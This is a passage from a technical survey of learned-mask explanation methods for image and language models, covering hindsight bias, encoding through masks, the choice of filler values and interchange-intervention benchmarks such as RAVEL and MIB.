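Both errors start with an explainer or a search that has access to the answer. In hindsight bias, it uses the answer to select what it can discard, but what it keeps, such as "warm" in the invented review, is still real evidence for the verdict. In encoding, the choice of what to keep conveys the answer, as when an explainer keeps "and" to signal a positive review even though the word itself is no evidence for the verdict. The two overlap in the troponin case, because the kept image is real evidence and its selection also reveals something about a feature left out.

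Hindsight bias and codes passed through the mask also have different remedies. Amortization is a remedy for hindsight bias, but it makes a code like L2X's possible, because the explainer and predictor need many shared inputs to establish one. Random masks prevent the predictor from learning such a code but do little about hindsight bias. REAL-X's explainer still receives the whole review, and if "warm" and "funny" provide the same evidence, its penalty rewards dropping one of them.

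Denying the explainer access to later layers and the final prediction should help with both errors, but only if the explainer is too limited to find the answer by itself. L2X's explainer has no such access, but it receives the raw pixels, and in the digit experiment it had three hidden layers of 200 units, enough to recognize the digits without help. DiffMask's single-position classifiers are much more restricted, at least until the hidden states they receive contain the answer.

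## What is put in place of the removed part

A trained network does arithmetic on a number for every pixel or a vector for every token, so any method that removes a part has to put another value in its place. Setting a pixel in a photograph to zero, for example, usually makes it black, and a black patch could be a shadow or a cat. The filled input may also be unlike anything in the training data. If the output then changes, the cause may be the filler rather than the loss of information.

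### Black patches in photographs

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect, which they call missingness bias. They compared two image classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs: ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. For ResNet-50, they coloured the removed patches black. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token and can process any number of tokens, so for ViT-S they left out the tokens for the removed patches. The remaining tokens kept the codes that mark their positions.

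ResNet-50 labelled one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. With half the patches blacked out, its predictions across all the images were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was black, they were largely unrelated to the photograph. ViT-S kept its original predictions for much longer, and when it switched, the new class was usually related to the old one.

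Replacing the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same results as black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognize photographs that were blurred all over, so blurring does not fully remove the information. Even with black patches, ViT-S did better than ResNet-50, so only part of its advantage comes from leaving tokens out.

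### Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks

Jain and colleagues also tested a 2017 method by Fong and Vedaldi, which fits a mask to one image by gradient descent. In this version, the mask has a value zᵢ between 0 and 1 for each patch, the filler is black, and the masked image x̂ also contains a little random noise. Gradient descent minimizes

score of the original class on x̂ + 0.01 · Σ (1 − zᵢ) + 0.2 · roughness of z.

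Unlike erasure, this method looks for the smallest part whose removal lowers the score. The roughness term penalizes differences between neighbouring patches, so that the removed patches form a region. Missingness bias is a threat to this method because, if a black patch almost anywhere lowers the score, the mask can lower it without covering the object.

Jain and colleagues evaluated the learned masks on ResNet-50 by blacking out patches in order of importance and counting how many images kept their prediction. Predictions changed at about the same rate whether the order came from the learned masks, from LIME or from random choice. Jain and colleagues conclude that missingness bias makes the learned masks indistinguishable from random ones.

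This conclusion needs some care because the test also uses black patches, which may make good masks look poor. For LIME, there is separate evidence that the explanations themselves suffer. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations for ResNet-50 with eight filler colours, and the top patches for any two colours agreed little more than random choices would.

They could not fit these masks to ViT-S with dropped tokens, because gradient descent needs mask values between 0 and 1, but a token is either present or absent. One way around this would be to multiply the attention that a token receives by its mask value, at every layer and before normalization. A mask value of zero would then have the same effect as dropping the token.

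### Choosing a filler

Each common filler has a different weakness.

| Filler | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Simple | Has a meaning of its own in images, and is not the vector of any word |
| Mask token | Familiar to BERT from its original training | Usually absent from later training on a specific task |
| Average value | Avoids extremes | A patch of uniform colour is still unnatural |
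| Learned baseline vector | Adapts to the model and layer | Training selects it for preserving outputs, whether or not it is natural |
| Samples from the data | Each value is ordinary by itself | They add new evidence, and the combination may be strange |
| Worst-case values | The result doesn't depend on a lucky choice | With no limit on the values, very little can be removed |

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa models from ten random seeds on two tasks, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and measured the loss of accuracy. Replacing the tokens with the mask token, or using an attention mask to stop the model from attending to them, reduced accuracy the least. In BERT models for movie reviews, replacing tokens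 with the zero vector lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. In RoBERTa models, deleting the tokens and closing up the text lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask did.

The remaining method samples plausible replacement words from a language model and averages the predictions. It was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it should produce the most natural text. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of how familiar the filled input is to the model, but replacement words can change a sentence's meaning while keeping it natural. If a language model completes the invented review "slow but … and …" with "dull" and "long", the result is an ordinary sentence, but the prediction should change. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish the effect of a filler's strangeness from the effect of the new evidence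 it adds.

### Three kinds of sufficiency

The filler also determines what it means for a subset to be sufficient. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Baseline sufficiency: the prediction stays the same when fixed values, such as mask tokens or black pixels, replace everything else.
- Probabilistic sufficiency: the prediction stays the same with at least a set probability when the other values come from a given distribution.
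- Robust sufficiency: the prediction stays the same for every value that the other parts can take within a set distance of the original input.

In the invented review "slow but warm and funny", "warm" is sufficient when the other words are replaced with blanks, because the model still gives 0.93 for "positive". With random replacement words, the text might become "dull but warm and long", so "warm" is sufficient only if such replacements rarely change the prediction. If any replacement words are allowed, "not even warm or funny" is enough to show that "warm" is not sufficient.

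Bassan and colleagues tested the same subsets of pixels under all three definitions, on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They used three methods to choose the subsets. Anchors samples changes to the input to find features that nearly always preserve the prediction. SIS is the backward selection that Carter and colleagues used. The third method is Fong and Vedaldi's. The last three columns show how often the subset was sufficient.

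| Method | Pixels kept (%) | Robust (%) | Probabilistic (%) | Baseline, black pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98 | 97.51 | 91.06 | 16.06 |
| SIS | 2.35 | 98.08 | 90.72 | 46.1 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 40.36 | 97.56 | 94.11 | 16.72 |

Robust sufficiency would be the strictest definition if the removed pixels could take any value. In this test, each could change by at most 0.12, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the digit stayed visible and almost any subset of pixels might pass. Filling with black is much harsher because it erases strokes. The background is already black, so every failure in the last column must come from erased parts of the digit.

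Bassan and colleagues also trained networks to return a sufficient subset together with each prediction. When the removed pixels were filled with black during training, the digit network kept 23.69% of the image. When they were filled with random values, it kept only 0.65%, about five of the 784 pixels, and the prediction stayed the same 99.11% of the time. Five pixels seem far too few to identify a digit so reliably. The network learned to classify and to choose pixels at the same time, so the positions of the chosen pixels may encode the answer, as in L2X's one-pixel code.

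For film reviews, the network kept more of the tokens when random words replaced the rest (49.7%) than when mask tokens did (28.96%). Bassan and colleagues suggest that random words, unlike mask tokens, can push the prediction the other way. A report that some subset is "sufficient" therefore means little unless it states what replaced the other tokens.

### Retraining after removal

Another approach is to train on filled inputs so that they are no longer out of distribution. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test of attribution methods. ROAR replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with the average colour in every training and test image. It then trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further.

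Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with filler reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the necessary information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images containing the filler.

Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with 4 informative features and 12 useless ones, and ranked the useless ones as most important. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as they removed the useless features, so this worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12.

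ROAR solves the problem of the unfamiliar filler, but the retrained network is not the one that needs explaining, and it may rely on different pixels. If several pixels hold the same information, accuracy may also stay high until all of them are removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They found that integrated gradients and two other common methods did no better than random rankings, and often did worse. This may be partly because the retrained network can predict the class from the pattern of pixels these methods remove, but not from a random pattern. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* also reports a persistent bias in ROAR's scores related to blurriness.

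ROAD, a later variant of ROAR, has the same bias, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot evaluate a single explanation.

Hase and colleagues wanted a test for individual explanations of the model actually in use, and they see a different problem with unfamiliar inputs. They argue that the training data never determined how the model should respond to the filler, even though, for one trained model, replacing part of the input is clearly what changed the output. For example, if a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words receives a mask token instead of a word, its answer depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random seed, and so does any explanation that uses that answer.

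Counterfactual Training prepares the model for masked inputs by adding a masked copy of every example to the training data. Each copy keeps the original label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on unmasked inputs by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between fillers. REAL-X uses random masks for a similar purpose, but it trains a separate predictor, which may not behave like the model being explained.

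Counterfactual Training has to happen before anyone can explain the model, so it doesn't help with a model that nobody can retrain. Hase and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee that it removes the influence of the random seed.

### Activation-Deactivation

In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) leave the image unchanged and switch off the computation that depends on the removed pixels. Their method for convolutional networks, ConvAD, needs no retraining. A convolutional layer computes each value from a small window of the layer below. ConvAD passes the mask through the network alongside the image, and if a window is entirely masked, it sets the resulting value to zero before the next convolution. They prove that the network's output is unchanged when nothing is masked.

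ConvAD still uses a filler, zero, but inside the network. Zero is a more ordinary value there, at least in networks with ReLU activations, which turn every negative number into zero. But a window at the edge of the masked region contains both masked and visible pixels, so ConvAD does not guarantee that no information about a removed part reaches the new output.

Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on three networks, with 150 images from each of three datasets. They searched for small sets of pixels that preserve the prediction, pasted each set onto 100 other backgrounds, and counted how often the network still predicted the same class. They report that ConvAD's sets were 30–40% more robust on average than those from other methods and transferred to other networks up to 22% better. On backgrounds taken from photographs of other classes, robustness was only about 20% at the strictest confidence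 setting.

The size of these sets complicates the comparison. The table gives the average percentage of pixels kept on ImageNet when a set had to preserve 90% of the original confidence. All the sets come from the same search method, ReX.

| Filler | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2 | RegNetY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10.97 | 17.40 | 6.29 |
| Average | 13.04 | 17.35 | 6.70 |
| Minimum value | 20.27 | 18.29 | 10.16 |
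| Maximum value | 21.84 | 18.54 | 9.68 |
| ConvAD | 23.78 | 26.70 | 15.92 |

ConvAD keeps the most pixels for every network, and a larger piece of the original photograph is more likely to keep its class on a new background. Chanchal and colleagues dismiss the high transferability of a rival method because its explanations are so large, but the same objection applies to their own method to a lesser degree. Comparing sets of equal size would show how much of the advantage remains. The table also shows that changing an ordinary filler from zero to the maximum doubles the size of the explanation for ResNet-50. No ordinary filler was the most robust for every network and dataset.

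### Hindsight bias with a natural filler

Hindsight bias would remain even with a perfect filler. In the digit-counting task, suppose that a 3 replaces every removed digit of the sequence 8, 1, 8, 3, 8, 1. The result is always a sequence that could have appeared in the training data. But 8, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 still has more 8s than 1s, so erasure can reduce the explanation to a single 8, even though the network had to count three 8s and two 1s in the original sequence.

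Experiments by Hase and colleagues suggest that the same is true of language models. The researchers give information selected after the decision was made as an example of a misleading explanation, but their own best search works this way. It starts from ten random subsets of the tokens and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping those that better preserve the known prediction. A second version looks for the tokens whose removal most reduces confidence in that prediction. The table shows how many points of confidence BERT lost in each case, before and after Counterfactual Training. A negative number means that confidence rose.

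| Dataset | Only the best subset kept, standard model | Same, after Counterfactual Training | Most damaging tokens removed, standard model | Same, after Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ | −1.17 | −3.52 | 72.78 | 47.80 |
| Evidence Inference | −20.76 | −20.33 | 56.31 | 38.71 |
| FEVER | −2.04 | −3.66 | 37.72 | 24.07 |
| MultiRC | −10.17 | −9.77 | 39.95 | 26.96 |

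On every dataset except SNLI, removing tokens did much less damage after the training, so part of the original damage probably came from the unfamiliar filler. But the best subsets preserved the prediction about as well as before, and on Evidence Inference and MultiRC the model remained 10 to 20 points more confident in a fragment than in the whole text. Familiar filler evidently does not stop a search from finding small sufficient subsets. Counterfactual Training may, however, help fragments remain sufficient, because it trains the model to give them the original label.

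SNLI is different, perhaps because its sentences are so short that a fragment may be only a word or two. Feng and colleagues had found that models were overconfident about such fragments, and the training here reduced that confidence.

Amortization does not make a filled input natural. If black patches push ResNet-50 toward "crossword puzzle" in every photograph, an explainer trained on many photographs could learn to keep patches of background just to limit the amount of black. Its explanations would then include patches that had no effect on the original prediction. DiffMask's learned baseline vector may reduce this problem, but nothing in its training makes the filled input resemble a real one. Training the same explainer with several fillers would show which parts of its masks depend on the filler.

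## Later mask methods for images, text and language models

Later systems apply learned masks to image classifiers, token-sequence classifiers and the hidden units of language models. Each system's exposure to hindsight bias depends on whether it shares a mask or an explainer across the data, and whether the explainer has access to the answer when it selects what to keep. An explainer can get the answer without using the final prediction, as L2X's did when it recognized the digits by itself.

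### Image patches

*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies DiffMask to vision transformers, with the same objective and the same kind of learned baseline vector. It uses one explainer for all images. For a 12-layer transformer, the explainer consists of 14 small classifiers. Two take the patch vectors as input, one before and one after the model adds position information, and the other 12 take the hidden states at each layer. The mask is the product of all 14 outputs.

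Vision DiffMask returns only the mask that uses every layer, whereas DiffMask returns a mask for each depth. Vision DiffMask is amortized but has full look-ahead.

To test faithfulness, Nalmpantis and colleagues trained a transformer to count the red patches in a three-by-three grid, which it did with 100% accuracy. They accept either all the red patches or all the others as a correct explanation, since either set determines the count. In their examples, Vision DiffMask always returns one of these sets, but three other methods sometimes don't: attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers; Grad-CAM, which weights feature maps by their gradients; and a 2021 method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. They show only example pictures and give no score for the whole test set.

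This test can't detect hindsight bias. In DiffMask's digit task, the answer was yes or no, and keeping a single 8 could preserve it. Here the answer is the exact count. If a grid has four red patches and the filler counts as "not red", removing any one of them changes the answer to three, so exact erasure would also keep all four. Because the test accepts two opposite explanations, it checks which patches are sufficient for the answer, not which ones the transformer counted.

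On CIFAR-10 photographs, Nalmpantis and colleagues removed parts of each image in order of importance and measured the area under the resulting curves.

| Order of removal and measure | Vision DiffMask | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout | Chefer, Gur and Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least important first, divergence (lower is better) | 17.4 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| Least important first, accuracy (higher is better) | 21.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
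| Most important first, divergence (higher is better) | 39.3 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 50.5 |
| Most important first, accuracy (lower is better) | 12.9 | 12.6 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Vision DiffMask does best in the first two comparisons, which are close to its training objective, and comes third in the other two. Nalmpantis and colleagues explain that it gives patches scores close to 0 or 1, so the test removes the important patches in an almost arbitrary order.

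Training is also unstable, and with the same settings it converges from only some random starts. If the first masks hide too much, the explainer can end up masking the whole image, so Nalmpantis and colleagues start the explainer with about 30% of the image masked.

### An explainer that starts as a copy of the classifier

*Learning to Explain* (Barkan, Asher and colleagues, 2023) introduced LTX, in which the explainer receives only the image and the classifier stays frozen. For a vision transformer, the explainer starts as a copy of the classifier, with a new final part that turns the last state at each patch into a score from 0 to 1. At the start of training it therefore computes the same hidden states as the classifier, though it never receives them, so in practice it has as much look-ahead as Vision DiffMask.

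LTX first trains its explainer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. The loss rewards a high probability for the predicted class on the masked image and penalizes large masks. LTX then takes up to 25 further training steps on each image it explains. These steps undo much of the protection that amortization gives against hindsight bias, because they fit the explainer to the classifier's output for a single image. GNNExplainer does the same kind of search, but LTX has a better starting point because its explainer is already trained.

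For one vision transformer, LTX scored 64.83 when pixels were blacked out from least to most important, against 54.61 for the best rival (higher is better). In the opposite order, it scored 11.19 against 17.03 (lower is better). But Barkan and colleagues monitored these two tests during training, and the method can keep whichever fine-tuning step does best on the image being explained, an advantage the rivals did not have. LTX also led on two related tests that it did not monitor, although these also black out pixels in order of importance. On a convolutional network, it did worse than a rival on one of them, 50.52 to 51.50.

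Scores for the explainer before fine-tuning would show how much of the lead comes from fitting each image. In one example from Barkan and colleagues, the prediction changed once 20% of the pixels were black when using the explainer without fine-tuning, and at 10% after four steps of fine-tuning. That is an improvement on the test, but a search with hindsight would produce it too.

### One mask per class

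LTX can also explain a class that the model did not predict, by fine-tuning toward that class. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) produces class-specific masks without fine-tuning. Its explainer is a small bidirectional LSTM that reads the tokens and returns a mask for every class at once. Training combines the masks for the sequence's true classes into a target mask. The loss rewards correct classification from the target mask and maximum uncertainty from its complement, and penalizes large or jagged masks.

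An explainer can produce a mask for every class without knowing the answer, but look-ahead returns if somebody uses the label to choose which mask to train or show. In the digit task, the rule "keep only the 8s" failed on sequences where the right answer was no. With separate masks for yes and no, the yes mask doesn't have to preserve a no during training. "Keep only the 8s" then works on every sequence used to train that mask, and the explanation leaves out the 1s that the network counted. Rewarding uncertainty from the complement would not help much, since without the 8s this network answers no whether or not the 1s are present. A bidirectional LSTM can also tell positions apart, so it could learn to keep only the first 8.

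Neither Barkan and colleagues nor Berman and colleagues discuss this problem. Barkan and colleagues come closest when they note that the explainer doesn't need the class as an input, because it gets information about the class from the classifier's gradients. They present class-specific maps as an advantage. These maps are useful for asking what in an image would support a given class, which is a different question from what the model used to reach its prediction.

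In the 2026 paper, Berman and colleagues explain a frozen classifier that assigns each DNA sequence to one of 4 superkingdoms, one of 55 phyla and one of 1,878 genera. Despite its title, the paper has no experiment on ordinary text. The figures are balanced accuracies on sequences held out from training, with every class given equal weight.

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom (%) | Phylum (%) | Genus (%) |
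|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 99.05 | 97.39 | 71.67 |
| Masked sequence | 98.39 | 95.51 | 69.88 |
| Complement of the mask | 46.70 | 28.21 | 5.71 |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42 | 52.6 | 40.86 |
| Kept pieces of the rounded mask, classified separately | 69.98 | 49.92 | 36.32 |

The mask values are high, averaging 0.73, and even the low ones rarely reach zero. A value of 0.25 shortens a token's vector without changing its direction, so the classifier can still identify the token. Rounding removes the tokens with low values, and accuracy on phyla falls by more than 40 points. Either these tokens supplied much of the evidence, or the classifier handles fully blanked tokens badly. In both cases, the high accuracy in the second row does not show that the tokens with low values are unnecessary.

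The last row helps check for encoding because classifying each piece separately removes the pattern of blanks. Accuracy falls only a little further, so the blanks carry little of the information in the rounded masks. The unrounded values could still contain a code, which is worth checking for because the target mask comes from the true classes. If Berman and colleagues chose the test masks in the same way, that choice could have passed the correct label to the classifier. One could settle this by applying the mask for a wrong class and counting how often the classifier returns that class.

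Amortization is much faster here. After less than 16 hours of training, the explainer produced masks for all 103,638 test sequences in twenty minutes. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each of the three levels, so it would need about three months for the whole test set.

### A mask made before the prediction

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) trains a mask generator together with a ResNet-18 classifier. The generator produces a mask for each image, and random noise with the image's mean and spread fills the masked regions. The classifier makes one prediction from the masked image and another from the original. The method is therefore not post hoc, and it can explain only a classifier that was trained with it.

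Unlike erasure, this method takes its prediction from the masked run, so a region fully replaced by noise cannot have contributed any pixels to that prediction. The masked prediction is somewhat less accurate.

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 (%) | Unmasked prediction (%) | Masked prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47 | 73.81 | 67.04 |
| ImageNet | 70.22 | 69.76 | 68.02 |
| Brain MRI | 88.16 | 87.07 | 86.02 |

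The masks may still miss features that the unmasked prediction used. Formby and colleagues say that their masks show sufficient features, do not try to recover everything that contributed, and "should not be interpreted as a complete characterization of the model's decision process". They recommend comparing the masked and unmasked predictions. If these disagree, something outside the kept region probably mattered. If they agree, the kept region is sufficient, but the unmasked prediction may still have used the rest.

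The generator has no access to the classifier's layers, but it receives the whole image and can learn to recognize the object. Because it trains together with the classifier, it could also encode the class in the outline of the mask, as L2X did in the position of one pixel. The classifier also trains on whole images, which should make an arbitrary code harder to establish, but unlike REAL-X's predictor, it never trains on random masks. To test for this encoding, one could apply the mask made for a photograph of a dog to a photograph of a car. If the classifier leaned toward "dog", the outline would be conveying the class.

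Some evidence suggests that the kept content matters. When Formby and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto new backgrounds, masked predictions were right 59.97% of the time, against 57.23% for the ordinary network. But the size of a mask is a poor measure of how much of the image the classifier needs, because training pushes the mask values toward a distribution fixed in advance. In ultrasound images, masking the black background was nearly enough to match that distribution, and the masks were poorly focused.

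### One fixed mask for a whole task

An explainer returns a different mask for each input. A simpler option is to learn one mask over hidden units, the individual numbers in a hidden state, and apply it to every input in a task. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) did this for an LSTM language model with 1,300 hidden units. Each unit that the mask replaces gets its new value from a learned baseline vector b.

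The method reverses DiffMask's goal by looking for the fewest units whose replacement changes the prediction. For example, in a sentence that begins "The doctors", the mask and b should make the model give "admires" a higher probability than "admire". Training minimizes the ratio of the original word's probability to the alternative's, with a limit on the number of replaced units. A penalty also discourages changes to the model's other predictions.

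Replacing about 5 units at the subject of the sentence reversed the verb's number in 88.8% of cases. In sentences such as "The economist [verb] because he", replacing about 5.7 units reversed the pronoun in 95.8% of cases. Results were also stable across five language models trained from different random starts, averaging 88.7% with 4.7 units. The method converged about seven times faster than REINFORCE.

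The evaluation sentences were new, but they came from the same templates and word lists as the training sentences. For verbs, De Cao and colleagues used a fixed sentence structure with only 20 nouns and 15 verbs. They used 11,000 of these sentences for training and 1,000 for evaluation.

They conclude that a few units are responsible for each phenomenon and have no other discernible role. This conclusion calls for some caution, because the units selected depended on where they intervened. Every run selected units 79, 93, 498 and 630 when they replaced units only at the subject, but 79, 498 and 776 when they replaced units at every word. Unit 776, which an earlier study had already linked to number, is missing from the first list. The mask shows where a particular intervention can change the answer, but the model may also store the information elsewhere.

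Another problem is that the learned values can be extreme. To make the verb singular, the method set unit 776 to −1.00, the lowest value an LSTM unit can take. Ordinary sentences may never push the unit that far, so its effect at −1.00 may differ from its usual effect.

### Swapping in a state from another input

Later work avoids invented values by taking the replacement from a real run. If h(x) and h(x′) are the model's hidden states for an input x and a second input x′, the new state under a mask z is

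ĥ = z · h(x) + (1 − z) · h(x′).

A zero in the mask now means that the unit takes its value from x′. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses it because most other interventions set hidden states to values that no input would produce.

It also allows a more demanding test than removal. Suppose x asks for the continent of Paris and x′ mentions Tokyo. If the masked units carry the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". Merely losing "Europe" is not enough. The same swap should leave other facts alone, so the model should still say that people in Paris speak French. RAVEL measures both and averages them:

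score = ½ · (share of answers that change as they should + share that stay as they should).

A mask that swaps nothing scores 50% because it never changes an answer, and a mask that swaps everything scores about the same because it also changes answers that should stay the same.

The benchmark covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with 150 prompt templates. One split tests masks on new entities and another on new templates, which is stricter than the evaluation of the LSTM masks. Huang and colleagues compared several methods, including differential binary masking, which learns one fixed mask over units for each attribute. They found that a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) worked best. DAS learns new directions in the space of hidden states and swaps the values along them, rather than choosing among existing units.

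### Scores on held-out data

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included part of RAVEL in a broader benchmark, *MIB*. It has separate data for training, validation and testing, and one test set is kept private. They call the masking method desiderata-based masking, also abbreviated DBM. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from 2024. Each score is the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the expected output, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

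| What the swapped units should carry | DAS | Fixed mask | Whole state swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 47 (53) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 47 (57) |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the right answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 77 (100) |
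| Whether to carry a one in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 35 (45) |

The fixed mask scores higher than swapping the whole state on every average, but often only slightly. For countries, its average of 53 is barely above what a mask that swaps nothing would get. For the answer letter, swapping the whole state at the best layer also scores 100, so the mask's perfect scores are not evidence that it is precise. Mueller and colleagues chose the token position at each layer by its score, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

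They also tested a learned mask over the connections between a model's components, much like GraphMask's edge masks, but with one mask for a whole task. In a network trained to implement a known mechanism, the mask scored 0.74 for separating the right connections from the others, where 1 is perfect. The best method, which used gradients, scored 0.81, and a random ranking scored 0.44. This is one of the few tests of a task-wide mask against a known answer.

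Work since then has mostly changed the units that a mask selects from. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) learned binary masks over features derived from local regions of the space of hidden states. On the benchmark's validation data, these features did better than features learned without supervision and were often competitive with supervised methods. Entries to a competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) extended DAS with non-linear maps. A higher score from such a map needs careful interpretation, because Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores from flexible maps on untrained models.

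Small differences on this benchmark mean little. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) repeated one experiment three times and found a spread of ±0.9 points, about as much as a single test pair changes the score. Its other results, like those of the original benchmark, come from one run each. *PLOT* (2026) shows a better way to choose where to intervene. On a small task with a known solution, it trained the DAS baseline on one set of examples, chose the layer using a second set, and measured the score on a third, which was 0.997 out of 1.

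### Fitting a dataset

A fixed mask is the same for every input, so it cannot be fitted to one example or reveal the answer through which units it keeps. If a unit is essential for some inputs, the mask must keep it for the others too, which gives the same protection against hindsight bias as any amortized explainer. Applying the mask uses no information from the model, so there is no look-ahead at that point.

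Training a shared mask still uses the answers, for a whole dataset at once, so sharing the mask offers no protection if the same shortcut works on every example. Suppose a model chooses the plural verb when 2a + b is positive, where units a and b are both +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. For a plural subject, the sum is 3. Swapping in a from a singular sentence gives −1 and changes the verb, while swapping in only b gives 1 and leaves the verb the same. The smallest mask that changes the verb therefore contains only a, although the model used b every time. This is hindsight bias at the level of the task. Held-out sentences of the same kind would not expose it, but sentences in which a and b disagree would.

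The choice of second input matters for the same reason. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this choice largely defines the task. If x and x′ always differ in two ways, a mask can succeed by moving either difference, and the score doesn't show which one it moved.

A partial swap can also create a state that no input produces, even though every value in it is real. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared the effect of DAS with that of swapping the whole state on CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks. At every model size, the part selected by DAS had a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times the effect of the whole. This can happen when swapping the rest of the state has the opposite effect. If swapping one part moves the model 3 units toward the new answer and swapping the remainder moves it 1 unit back, the whole swap moves it 2 units, and a method that looks for the largest effect will leave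 the remainder out.

CausalGym also has a control task with arbitrary labels, similar to the one Hewitt and Liang used for probes. With the control score subtracted, DAS had a higher median than the whole swap for only the two smallest of nine models. This comparison is about learned directions, but the same effect can occur with a mask over units whenever its training rewards large changes in the output.

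The table below compares the systems by what they share, by their access to the answer and by how their developers tested them.

| System | Shared across data | Access to the answer | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision DiffMask | One explainer for all images | Yes, through the top layer | Counting red patches; removing patches in order |
| LTX | One explainer, then refitted to each image | Yes, through a copy of the classifier and the fine-tuning target | Removing pixels in order, partly with tests that also guided training |
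| DNA explainer from Berman and colleagues | One explainer for all sequences | The true label selects the mask in training | Accuracy on masks and their complements |
| Spatial Attention Noise Masking | One generator, trained with the classifier | Not directly, but it can recognize the object itself | Accuracy on masked images; new backgrounds |
| LSTM unit masks from De Cao and colleagues | One fixed mask per task | Only in training | Reversing predictions on new sentences from old templates |
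| Binary masks in RAVEL and MIB | One fixed mask per attribute or variable | Only in training | Swapping in states from other inputs, on held-out data |
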